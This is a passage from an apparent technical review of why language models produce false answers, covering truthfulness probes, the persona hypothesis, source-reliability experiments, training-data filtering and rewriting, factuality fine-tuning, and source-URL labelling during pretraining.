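The signal is real but weak. About 39% of Alpaca's answers were truthful in a related test. At that rate, a classifier that always predicted "untruthful" would be right 61% of the time, while the probe was right at most about 70% of the time. (The comparison looks better in F1, where the constant guess would score about 46% with the weighting the researchers used.)

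It is also unclear what the probe detects. It beat chance in five of the six largest categories, so topic isn't the whole explanation, though it did better on economics than on stereotypes. Joshi and colleagues think it probably picks up the style of the question or a false presupposition in it. For instance, "What does blood type AB reveal about your character?" falsely presupposes that blood type reveals character, and pages that ask this tend to answer as if it did. Detecting such cues would fit the persona hypothesis, but the probe could equally succeed by recognising trick questions that Alpaca handles badly.

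### Training on unrelated truths

In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca (trained it a little further) on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 164. Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality gives no information about whether one day's weather reflects the climate, so any improvement on the test questions should come from something more general than the facts. They also trained a copy on false answers. As controls, they trained two more copies on TriviaQA and MS MARCO, ordinary collections of questions that have few popular wrong answers. The table gives the share of truthful answers.

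| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Another set of misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| MS MARCO | 38% | 21% | 49% |

Neither control improved, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain. The gain also carried over to categories that the researchers left out of training, such as superstitions and conspiracies. Training on 20% of the questions worked as well as training on 80%. We would expect this if fine-tuning selects a persona the model already has instead of teaching it new facts.

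In the last column, which covers 83 questions from a different collection, training on true answers raised the score by only five points, and each figure has a margin of error of more than ten points. The large gain appears only within TruthfulQA, where, as Joshi and colleagues note, "no" is often the right answer. A model that had merely learned to reject a question's premise would therefore improve in every TruthfulQA category. The model could also have gained by becoming more cautious, because TruthfulQA counts "no comment" as truthful. Training on false answers provides better evidence of a general trait, since it lowered the score on the other collection from 54% to 31%.

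Some later evidence comes from a stronger model, GPT-4. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) placed ten question-answer pairs of varying truthfulness before a new question. It reports that GPT-4 was much less consistently truthful after untruthful pairs, although its average score changed little. The other models appeared unaffected, perhaps because they were too weak to pick up the pattern. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) builds on the hypothesis by examining whether a probe aimed at a model's persona carries over to new data better than one trained on its raw internal state.

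### Arithmetic with and without a truthful group

Because nobody can remove the truthful authors from the web to see whether a model needs them, Joshi and colleagues made up their own training text of equations by imaginary authors. Each equation started with a label for its author and used an invented operator with two possible meanings, one of which the researchers designated as true. For example, if an operator's true meaning was addition and its false meaning was subtraction, applying it to 3 and 2 would give a true answer of 5 and a false answer of 1. Truthful authors used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful authors used it at most 20% of the time.

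The researchers trained small networks from scratch on two kinds of text. In one, two authors were truthful about every operator and two about none. In the other, each author was truthful about a different set of operators, so every true meaning still appeared but no author was truthful about all of them. The researchers then trained probes on half of the operators and tested how well they predicted whether the network would answer truthfully on the other half. The probes scored higher, and their results varied less between runs, when the text included authors who were truthful about every operator.

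The next test was whether a network would extend an author's truthfulness or untruthfulness to an operator that the author had never used. Authors A, B and C used all four operators, while D, E, F and G used only three. When A and B were truthful and C was not, the network's answers for the fourth operator were true for G, who had been truthful about the other three, and false for D, who had been untruthful about them.

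The pattern broke down when A, B and C were each truthful about only two operators. The network gave false answers even for G, the most truthful of the four. The training author who most resembled G happened to use the false meaning of the fourth operator, and the network used that meaning for G too.

Just before the network answered, another set of probes could recover a digit of the true result with 92–100% accuracy and of the false result with 79–96%, whichever author was speaking. Control probes for the result of an unrelated operation reached 45–48% and 24–25%. The network therefore seems to compute both answers and then pick the one that fits the author. If large models do the same, fine-tuning for truthfulness only has to change how they choose, which would explain why a few examples are enough.

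The toy world is easier than the web because a label names the author, whereas a real model has to infer the author from the prose, and because the truthful authors agree on almost everything. A more serious limitation is that the researchers chose at random which of the two meanings to call "true", so swapping the names would not change the network's task. The network learned that certain authors belong together, and it would learn a close-knit group of conspiracy theorists just as well. The experiment shows how a model could tell such groups apart, but not how it could identify which group is right.

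### Learning more from reliable sources

A source's reliability could also matter earlier, while the model is still learning a fact. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by replacing the names of famous people with random strings. Their training text contained questions and answers about these aliases and, as separate documents, definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the questions and answers, so the answers would describe xyz as a queen, while definitions with the unreliable tag never agreed with them.

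The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, some with the reliable tag and some with the other, but no questions. Afterwards it was better at answering questions about the new people whose definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. Nothing in the second round rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, so the first round must have changed how it learned. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, and compare the two tags to Wikipedia and the forum 4chan.

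The difference grew as the tags became more informative about reliability, and it disappeared when they carried no information about it. At 95% reliability, the model absorbed the occasional false definitions with the reliable tag more than the occasional true ones with the unreliable tag. A mistake in a good encyclopedia might likewise do more damage than one on a disreputable forum, because the encyclopedia is usually right.

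The effect may come from how training adjusts the network. After the first round, the adjustment for learning a reliable-tag definition was more closely aligned with the adjustments for answering questions about the same alias than the adjustment for an unreliable-tag definition was. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this alignment but could not establish what causes it. In their standard setup, a probe of the model's state during a question could not detect which tag had introduced the alias, so the model probably does not recall the source and then discount it. If real pretraining works the same way, a model may give less weight to a dubious page during training but be unable to say later where a fact came from.

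One exception is that when the researchers asked directly who an alias referred to, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one. It may have learned mainly to discount the unreliable source. But when the model trained on all the data in a single round, it did best on definitions with the reliable tag, and the researchers can't explain the difference. The datasets were all artificial, and the effect first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters.

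Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, used more natural labels. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on conflicting descriptions of 60 imaginary chatbots, attributed to "TechNews" and "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included unattributed descriptions that agreed with one of the two sources. They varied how often these descriptions agreed with TechNews, then asked the model about the other 20 chatbots.

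When TechNews had always been right, GPT-3 gave its version in 98% of cases. The figure was 100% when TechNews was 90% reliable, 92% at 75%, and 60% at 50%. A model that matched the sources' track record would have given TechNews's version only 75% of the time at 75% reliability, so GPT-3's 92% is closer to always giving the likelier answer. This experiment tested recall of a description. When the model had to carry out the chatbot's task, Berglund and colleagues found the early results inconclusive.

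### Preferences for news brands and websites

Models trained on real text seem to have learned the reputations of real publishers. *Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Liao and Cao made screenshots of six bland news articles, on subjects such as a reservoir repair, and changed only the name at the top of the page. They asked each model whether the page showed a credible, trustworthy news source and compared its probabilities for "yes" and "no".

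Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the main model tested, answered "yes" with a probability of about 99.8% when given the name of the New York Times and about 1% when given that of the National Enquirer. Its ranking of eight outlets correlated at 0.88 with ratings by Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news sources, although with so few outlets the true correlation could be much lower. The model also put some outlets in the wrong order, rating the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror when the website ranks the Mirror higher.

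Liao and Cao then wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One cited named sources and public records, and the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational wording. The outlet's reputation affected the verdict about 1.8 times as much as this difference did. The average probability of a "yes" was about 83% for a badly sourced article from a well-regarded outlet, but only 27% for a well-sourced article from a poorly regarded one. When asked whether the article cited specific sources, the model answered according to the text and almost ignored the outlet, so it could apparently detect the sourcing but gave it less weight in its verdict.

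An outlet's reputation outweighed an article's sourcing in five of the seven models. This is less alarming given that the main question was about a "news source", which could reasonably be taken to mean the newspaper rather than the article. An instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet removed 89% of the effect. A web address alone could have a similar effect to reputation. A named author or an appeal to authority in the text never outweighed the sourcing, and page layout did so in only one model. The models seem to rely more on what they have learned about particular outlets than on general signs of respectability.

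Preferences for sources also affect what models choose. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found strong preferences that were similar across models, especially in large language models. Liao and Cao note that these preferences persisted when models were told to ignore them, unlike most of the effect in their own experiment. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tested 12 models that search on a user's behalf for things such as products, hotels or papers. When an item from a preferred site met one requirement fewer than an item from an avoided site, the models chose it about two thirds of the time. They almost never chose the item from the avoided site when it was the one that met fewer requirements. Putting a preferred site's label on an item made the models choose it more often. Supplying missing information weakened the preference, which suggests that models partly use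 the source to fill gaps in what they know about an item.

### Truth, or the style of trustworthy writers?

These results could mean that models represent whether a claim is true, or that they represent whether it sounds like something written by people who are usually right. Both readings predict the same results for most web text, but their predictions differ for false claims in formal prose. For example, the false claim "Carassius auratus retains learned associations for approximately three seconds" sounds like a zoology textbook, while the true claim "lol my goldfish remembered the food tub for months" sounds like a forum post. A probe that marks the first as true and the second as false is tracking style.

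Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, came close to this test. They invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two conflicting sets of facts, such as two birth dates and two employers. They presented each set in five texts, using one style for the first set and another for the second. After fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on these texts, they checked which version the model assigned a higher probability in short, neutral sentences. A score of 50% would mean no preference.

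| Styles compared | Share of facts on which the model preferred the first |
|---|---|
| News over novels | 63.9% |
| Scientific reports over novels | 61.8% |
| News over social media | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling over poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific reports over social media | 59.1% |
| News over scientific reports | 50.3% |
| Social media over novels | 50.2% |

The people don't exist, so neither version was true and the model had only style to go on. It still favored the news version over the novel version when the test sentences imitated a novel, so it wasn't simply matching their style. Within one model family, larger models had a stronger preference for news over social media.

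Li and colleagues also changed the preference by adding plainly worded texts that confirmed some of the conflicting facts. When these texts supported news and novels equally often, the preference for news disappeared, and when they supported the novels nine times out of ten, it reversed. Formal style thus seems to act as a clue that a text will agree with other texts. On the real web, claims that many texts agree on are often true, but the same clue would also favor a misconception that many respectable publications repeat. The experiment used fine-tuning, so it is an inference that pretraining creates the preference in this way.

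New facts about unknown people are a special case because the model has nothing to check them against. With familiar facts, there is evidence for more than style. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained probes on short true and false statements in plain language. They then fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical characters, training each copy on 300 in-character answers. A copy playing Darwin, for instance, should endorse the luminiferous aether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light.

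The copies kept to their roles almost perfectly, but the probe's score for the characters' false beliefs rose by only 0.05, on a scale where an average false statement scores 0 and an average true one scores 1. When the researchers replied that many experts disagreed, the copies defended the false beliefs only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true beliefs. A model can therefore speak as an author who is wrong while still representing the claim internally as mostly false. This fits the result from the arithmetic network, which computed both answers before choosing one.

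Some kinds of training change the model's internal state more. A more intensive method of character training raised the defence rate to 62% and the probe's reading by 0.12. Training the model on bad medical advice, which tends to make a model behave badly in many unrelated ways, raised the probe's reading on falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. The copy that Joshi and colleagues trained on false answers may have changed in a similar way, but they didn't measure its internal state on true and false statements.

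Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, and their figures give some support to that concern. The outdated beliefs scored 0.43 after role-play training, so they must have scored about 0.38 beforehand, well above an average falsehood. The probe may respond partly to how often people have written something, since old books and histories of science often mention the aether.

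A model could learn to represent truth without any clue from style. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a very small network on text in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones, so recognising a falsehood helped to predict what came next. The network first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false. Experiments with pretrained models supported this pattern. The explanation is close to the persona hypothesis, because statements by the same author tend to be true or false together. However, the model could identify a careless author by the errors alone.

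None of these experiments varies truth and style independently for facts that a model has already learned. A decisive test would present true and false claims in both formal and casual prose, and would include popular falsehoods and little-known truths to separate truth from how often a claim appears in the training text. Existing evidence suggests that the result would depend on how well known the fact is. For well-known facts, a large model would probably mark a false claim in textbook prose as false, since probes can already separate true from false statements written in the same plain style. For obscure facts, style and reputation may be the only cues available, and the model would probably treat the false claim as true.

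Models also fabricate most readily about obscure facts, and, as the example of the careful biographer showed, imitating a truthful author does little to prevent this.

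## Does selecting or rewriting the training text reduce the errors?

If unreliable pages cause a model's false answers, training it on better pages should reduce them. Developers therefore choose, filter, reweight or rewrite the training text, which is called curation. Curation clearly changes models' scores on general tests, but those tests hardly measure hallucination. Fine-tuning on carefully chosen text can greatly reduce the share of false claims, partly because the model's answers then contain far fewer claims. But filtering can also remove rare facts, which models are most likely to make up.

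### How curation works

The simplest filters are rules that drop pages from blocked web addresses, pages with blacklisted words, and pages that are too short or repetitive. Deduplication then removes copies and near-copies.

Other filters use a classifier that scores each page for quality. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes the one used for FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of 1.3 trillion tokens. An assistant model from the Llama 3 family rated sample pages, and a classifier trained on those ratings picked out the "educational" pages. Another public collection, DCLM-Baseline, uses a fast classifier trained on examples of good text.

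These steps remove most of a crawl. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied several filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl.

| Filter | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|
| Common English words must appear | 50.4% |
| No heavy repetition | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| All of these and similar rules (RefinedWeb) | 13% |
| RefinedWeb, deduplication and a quality classifier (DCLM-Baseline) | 2.1% |

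The first rule in the table requires at least two occurrences of words from a list of eight, such as "the", "to" and "of". A page consisting only of the false sentence "The species is native to the rivers of southern France" would pass. The forum remark "mine goes mental when he hears the food tub lol" would fail, and so would the true sentence "Goldfish can retain learned associations for months." Real pages are longer, so ordinary English prose usually passes, whether or not it is true.

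Developers also decide how much of each kind of text to include, and they can have a language model rewrite pages. Two published recipes, WRAP and Nemotron-CC, turn web pages into cleaner prose, lists of facts, or questions and answers. Some developers also generate whole textbooks and exercises.

### Which registers make a better model?

Building on the counts of tokens per register in HPLT v2, Myntti and colleagues trained a separate model on each register, on several combinations of registers, and on the full mix. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens, with some text repeated for the smaller registers. The table gives the average score on nine multiple-choice tests, on which random guessing would score about 31%.

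| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best combination | 47.5% |
| FineWeb, a filtered public collection | 46.6% |
| Texts that are both how-to and informational | 46.5% |
| Full mix | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of a thing or person | 45.2% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| How-to | 44.7% |
| Narrative (news and blogs) | 44.1% |
| Informational description | 43.7% |
| Interactive discussion | 43.1% |
| Spoken | 42.2% |
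| News only | 41.8% |
| Informational persuasion | 39.3% |
| Machine translation | 37.4% |
| Lyrical | 35.8% |

The full mix beat each of the nine main registers, and only the hybrid of how-to and informational text beat the full mix. News did surprisingly badly, given that it is edited prose. Opinion, which includes reviews and sermons, did about as well as instructions.

The best combination took equal parts of the hybrid class, how-to, description and opinion. Removing the opinion texts lowered its score to 46.6%. Adding narrative instead lowered it slightly, to 47.2%, and adding both narrative and forum discussion lowered it to 46.4%. Myntti and colleagues trained only one model on each dataset, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance.

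The averages also hide large differences between tests. The how-to model was among the best at physical common sense but among the worst on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge in 57 subjects. The informational description model scored highest on MMLU but poorly or moderately on most other tests. Which text counts as good therefore depends on what the developer tests, and a different set of nine tests might have favoured news.

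None of these tests measures hallucination or whether a model keeps to one register, because the models only choose among listed answers. The models also averaged just under 30% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so their scores reveal little about what they knew. The experiment is good evidence that register affects a model's abilities, but it provides almost no information about factual errors.

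### Does poor text do harm?

A survey that Myntti and colleagues cite concluded that whether and when quality filtering improves models is still an open question. Mohri and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on the available computing power. They trained models on their unfiltered sample and on the five filtered versions, then measured the loss on three cleaner collections of text. Small models did better with most of the filters. But once models had at least 330 million parameters and had gone through the text enough times, the unfiltered sample gave a lower loss than any filtered version.

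They then added junk text, some of it random strings and some of it real web pages with the words shuffled. Larger models almost overcame the effect of the random strings and even benefited from the shuffled pages. A shuffled version of "The capital of France is Paris" still puts "France" and "Paris" together.

The hidden-source account would predict some of this. Random strings look nothing like an encyclopedia, so a model that infers a text's source well can learn to predict both without confusing them. Mohri and colleagues offer a similar intuition, that larger models are better at telling the two apart.

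One limit of the result is that DCLM-Baseline's filter left only about 14 million tokens of the sample, so a model has to train on the same text far more often than a commercial model would. For a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training without a filter might become the best option at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. By their own rule of thumb, that is about 700 times the computation needed to train a trillion-parameter model once on the whole crawl, so for now filtering still saves a great deal of computation.

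They too measured loss, and a lower loss does not mean fewer false statements. They acknowledge that non-factual text could do harm if it looks just like good text, although they did not find large amounts of such text in Common Crawl.

### Which false answers could filtering remove?

Filtering could reduce imitative falsehoods if it removed the pages that repeat them. If a model's training text never linked knuckle-cracking to arthritis, nothing in that text would lead the model to favour that answer. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey, predicts that textbook-style curation will improve factual consistency by excluding low-quality and speculative sources, but it doesn't measure the effect.

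A quality classifier scores a page by its wording. It can remove a forum thread about miracle cures, but it will keep a misconception in a well-edited magazine and remove a badly spelled post that gives correct advice. Such filtering may still lower the share of false claims, because careful writing and careful checking often go together. The size of any reduction depends on the subject and can't be determined from better test scores.

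Removing every bad example could have a drawback. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2025 study arguing that models trained on some toxic text represent toxicity more clearly inside the network, which makes toxic behaviour easier to remove in post-training. The same might hold for misconceptions. If a popular error never appears in the training text, the model can't learn which kinds of writer make it, and someone may still bring up the error in a prompt.

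Filtering can't remove fabrications this way because they don't appear on any page of the training text, and the careful biographer's entries would pass any quality filter. To reduce fabrication, curation has to either give the model more of the missing facts or train it to make fewer claims.

### Fine-tuning on true text

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tests what kind of training text most reduces a model's false claims. The researchers fine-tuned three chat models of about seven billion parameters to write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. The training text came either from Wikipedia or from the model's own answers.

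The researchers split each of the model's answers into individual claims and filtered them in one of two ways. One filter kept only the claims that the relevant Wikipedia article supported. The other used a probe on the model's internal state and kept the claims that the model seemed to represent as true. If no claim survived, they replaced the answer with a refusal such as "I'm sorry, I don't know much about [person]." They kept the number of claims per text equal across the methods so that length would not explain the differences between them.

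The table shows the results when Mistral-7B then wrote biographies of people it had not been fine-tuned on. A claim counts as supported if the person's Wikipedia article confirms it.

| Fine-tuning text | Supported claims | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Own answers, claims kept at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
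| Own answers, checked against Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Own answers, checked with the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Fine-tuning on the model's own text, filtered by the probe, worked better than fine-tuning on Wikipedia, even though more of the model's text was false. Fine-tuning on true text sometimes made models less accurate. For example, Wikipedia's plot summaries lowered the share of supported claims from 47.4% to 25.8% for Llama 2 and from 28.7% to 21.4% for Gemma.

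The researchers' explanation is that Wikipedia contains many facts the model never learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning on these facts teaches the model to state such details whether or not it has learned them, and it then does the same when writing about new people. In support of this, filtering with the probe generally helped most with the people and topics that are rarest in a large public collection of web text. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (2025) applies the same idea to example instructions. According to the paper, the examples developers consider best often contain expert-level answers full of information unfamiliar to the model, so its method selects examples that match what the model has already learned.

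Much of the improvement comes from brevity. Keeping claims at random, with no regard for truth, raised the supported share almost as much as training on Wikipedia did. Multiplying the averages in the table gives a rough idea of the trade. Before fine-tuning, a biography contained about 19 supported claims and 44 unsupported ones. After fine-tuning on the text filtered with the probe, it contained about 8 supported claims and 2 or 3 unsupported ones. A reader who wants a reliable summary gains a lot, while one who wants detail loses more than half of the correct information. (Some unsupported claims may be true, since a Wikipedia article doesn't contain everything about a person.)

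The improvement carried over to other subjects. After Mistral was fine-tuned on its own filtered biographies, the share of supported claims in its medical definitions rose from 34.6% to 53.6%, and it didn't refuse any requests. Biographies contain little medicine, so the model must have learned something about when to make a claim.

Most of these gains are probably reductions in fabrication, because people share few misconceptions about minor public figures or the plots of obscure novels. The gains also come from fine-tuning finished chat models, so they don't show that filtering the pretraining text would have the same effect.

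### Making rare facts more likely

Another approach is to improve the model's recall of rare facts. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) attribute hallucination mainly to imbalance in the training text rather than errors in it. If one brand's red shoes appear in the text a thousand times as often as another brand's blue shoes, a model may learn to continue "shoes are" with "red" whatever the brand. The frequent fact then displaces the rare one, as Einstein displaced Fermi in the questions about relativity.

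Their method continues pretraining on pairs of a true answer and a popular wrong one. They find the wrong answers by letting the model answer many questions of the same type and collecting what it says most often. For each pair, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p(\text{true})}{p_0(\text{true})} - \beta \log\frac{p(\text{false})}{p_0(\text{false})}\right) + \lambda L_{\text{text}}$$

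where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under the original model, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constants β and λ set the strength of the two parts. The first part falls when the true answer gains on the false one. The second part, the usual next-token loss on the true statement, is necessary because the first can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the false one drops faster.

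Liu and colleagues tested this on PopQA, a collection of about 14,000 questions, many of them about little-known people and things. Before the additional training, Qwen3-4B, a base model with four billion parameters, answered 13.1% of the questions correctly. Training with only the first part of the loss, which targets popular falsehoods, lowered this to 9.7%. Ordinary continued training on the facts raised it to 30.0%, and the full method raised it to 37.7%. Training against popular falsehoods therefore helped only when the model also learned the facts.

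But Liu and colleagues used about 13,000 PopQA questions in training, so few can have been left for an independent test. The model may have improved mostly by learning the answers to those questions, so the gain doesn't show that it would invent less about a person it hadn't trained on. The model's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, also fell from 71.8% to 66.1%, although Liu and colleagues report no noticeable decline in general ability.

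In *AFCS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) change the training text instead of the loss. They observe that a model asked to rewrite an article tends to keep the main points and leave out minor people, rows of lists and exact dates. Their method therefore first extracts individual facts, such as who won an award in a given year. A language model checks each fact against the article and then writes summaries, paraphrases, continuations and questions that must include it. They extracted 313 million facts from 6.7 million Wikipedia articles, 29% of them from tables and information boxes. HPLT v2's processing discards tables, so it can lose such facts before any filter runs.

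They then continued pretraining OLMo-3-7B, an open base model, on different versions of the same articles. SimpleQA consists of short questions, each with one checkable answer.

| Version of Wikipedia | Facts kept | SimpleQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 3.6% | 23.1% |
| Original text | all | 3.9% | 25.2% |
| Rewritten with WRAP | 73% | 4.0% | 25.7% |
| Rewritten with Nemotron-CC | 77% | 4.0% | 26.4% |
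| Rewritten fact by fact | 85% | 5.6% | 29.8% |

Ordinary rewriting lost about a quarter of the facts but still gave slightly better results than the original text on these two tests, perhaps because the model saw the remaining facts in several wordings. On two other tests, it gave slightly worse results. Rewriting fact by fact gave the best results on all four tests and helped most with obscure subjects. Accuracy rose from 11.6% to 20.6% for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had 100 to 1,000 views a month, but stayed at about 50% for those with more than 10,000.

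Rewriting can also add errors. Wang and colleagues checked 500 articles and found that 94.1% of the extracted facts were correct. At that rate, the whole set would contain about 18 million wrong facts. Yet omitting the automatic check lowered the SimpleQA score only from 5.6% to 5.5%. The check may catch few of the errors, or errors at this rate may matter less than having the facts.

Even with the best version, the model correctly answered fewer than one in ten SimpleQA questions. Missing text explains only part of this. For a corrected version of the test, the Wikipedia collection verifiably contained 55.5% of the answers, but the model answered only 6.2% of the questions correctly. When it had 64 tries at each question, it gave at least one right answer for 37.5% of them. It had therefore stored something about many facts that it couldn't reliably produce.

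### Can a cleaner corpus increase fabrication?

A fact that appears on several sites may appear only once, or not at all, after filtering. If a filter kept one page in fifty at random, a fact on 100 pages would have an 87% chance of surviving on at least one, while a fact on four pages would have only an 8% chance. Real filters are more likely to keep informative pages than spam, but rare facts still have fewer chances to survive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that accuracy falls sharply for rarely mentioned people and things.

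A model fabricates a fact missing from its training text only if it has still learned to state facts of that kind. A filter that removed every biography would remove people's birthdays, but it would also remove the examples that teach the model to state them. Fabrication is worst when the corpus has enough biographies to teach the model to give birthdays but too few to supply the dates.

Textbook-like data comes close to this. Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on such text, much of it written by other models. Textbooks explain how things work in a confident tone but seldom include obscure facts such as a minor novelist's birth date, so one would expect a model trained this way to reason better than it answers short factual questions. A low score on such questions wouldn't show that the textbook-like data was at fault, because the Phi models are also fairly small, and size itself affects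 scores. Before any extra training, the 32-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues tested scored 5.9% on SimpleQA, compared with 3.6% for the smaller one.

Wang and colleagues avoided this confusion by varying the number of facts while keeping the model and the amount of training the same. They turned all of the extracted facts into questions and answers to train one model, and only half of them to train another. Accuracy on PopQA was 23.1% before training, 27.0% with all the facts and 24.8% with half. Halving the facts removed more than half of the gain, even though the second model saw each remaining fact more often.

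This measures lost knowledge, not fabrication, because Wang and colleagues gave wrong answers and refusals the same score. Many of the lost points were probably confident errors, because the prompt showed the models five answered questions before each new one, which would encourage a base model to answer even when it didn't know. Confirming that would require counting wrong answers and refusals separately.

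Stricter filtering could also help. In an experiment on artificial data that Mohri and colleagues cite, junk text significantly reduced the amount of knowledge a model could store. Removing spam might therefore make room for rare facts, as long as the filter doesn't remove those facts too. A filter's effect on fabrication depends on which pages it drops, so the share of text it removes is a poor guide to its effect.

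### Whose writing do filters remove?

Filters also affect which communities a model learns from. Myntti and colleagues cite Jesse Dodge and colleagues (2021), who showed that filtering by web address biases the remaining text. They also cite *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, a 2022 study by Suchin Gururangan and colleagues, for the point that text chosen as the standard of quality can be biased in language, topic or demographics. A classifier trained to select similar text will tend to favor the same kinds of writers. If the standard is edited newspaper prose, a careful post in a dialect can score badly just because of its grammar.

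Some communities are nearly absent from the finished collections. *Data Caricatures* (2025) searched 12 public pretraining collections for African American Language, the variety of English associated with Black Americans. In the collection with the least, only 0.007% of documents contained it. The paper adds that hip hop lyrics, which many websites publish, are no substitute for ordinary conversation. A model trained on too many of them could learn a caricature of the dialect, like the exaggerated versions of rich and poor writers that assistants produced.

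*FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) labelled the web collections FineWeb and FineWeb-2 by region and cultural topic. It found some text for every combination of region and topic it examined, but the amount varied more than 100-fold between regions. These results don't show how much text the filters removed, since a community may have written little on the open web or the crawler may have missed what it wrote.

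Giving such text more weight helps only up to a point, and only with text the filter hasn't removed. To raise a dialect from 0.007% of documents to 1%, a developer would have to repeat each document about 140 times, but research that Mohri and colleagues cite found diminishing returns after about four repetitions. A developer would do better to collect more text from the community or stop the filter from removing it.

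A broader definition of quality seems more promising, and it doesn't have to lower test scores. *SmolLM2* reports that models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on academic tests, while models trained on DCLM, which has more conversational text, did better on two tests of common sense. A mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM came close to the better of the two on most of these tests. Opinion texts also improved the best combination in the register experiment. But these experiments broadened the range of registers and measured only test scores, so they don't show that the models learned more about any minority community or wrote its dialect better.

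Broadening the corpus also brings back some of the problems that filtering was meant to solve. Adding British text to an American collection can help the model serve both groups, but the model must then infer from a page's wording whether "first floor" means the ground floor or the one above it.

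## Does labelling training documents with their source reduce the errors?

Unlike filtering, which can only keep or drop a page, labelling lets a developer keep both British and American pages and mark which is which. The model then doesn't have to infer from a word like "lift" which floor "first floor" means. Labelling slightly raises scores on general tests and makes a model easier to steer afterwards, but the evidence that it reduces false answers is much weaker.

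### How labelling works

The most convenient label is the web address, because crawls already store it with the text. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the site's address on a separate line before each document, for example "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The model reads the label as context, but the training loss covers only the document's own tokens, so the model learns to use addresses but not to write them. (In early trials, including the label in the loss slightly lowered the models' scores.) In the sum over hidden sources, the label supplies much of the information about the source that the model would otherwise have to infer from the text, as the speaker vectors did in the Twitter network of 2016.

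A model trained only on text labelled with its web address performs poorly when a prompt doesn't begin with one, and people's questions rarely do. Such a model averaged 50.3% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for a model trained in the ordinary way. Gao and colleagues therefore label the first 90% of the training text and leave the last 10% unlabelled. They call this final stage a cooldown and the method MeCo, for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". Mixing the unlabelled documents in from the start worked nearly as well.

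Labelling documents with their source predates MeCo. In 2019 Nitish Shirish Keskar and colleagues trained a model called CTRL on documents that began with "control codes", such as the site a text came from, so that users could get a particular kind of text by putting its code before a prompt. Other researchers have since used dates, languages and human preference scores as labels. The MeCo paper adds the claim that labels improve a model even when the prompt doesn't include one.

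### Gains on general tests

Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on DCLM-Baseline, the filtered web collection described earlier. When testing the models, they put five worked examples before each question and included no source labels.

| Training | Tokens (billions) | Average of ten tests | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 160 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary, text selected more strictly | 160 | 56.0% | 37.8% |
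| Ordinary, more text | 240 | 56.7% | 37.8% |
| Labelled (MeCo) | 160 | 56.7% | 38.5% |

Labelling therefore matched the effect of training on 50% more text, with almost no extra computation. The average also rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points for models with 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and it rose for 1.6-billion-parameter models trained on two other web collections.

The gain is small and uneven. OpenBookQA (elementary science) and TruthfulQA account for 8.5 of the 10 points gained in total across the ten tests, and scores fell on three. Gao and colleagues trained one model for each setting. To estimate how much scores vary by chance, they repeated the last tenth of ordinary training three times on different text, and the average score varied by only about 0.1 points. Repeating the whole training run would probably have produced more variation.

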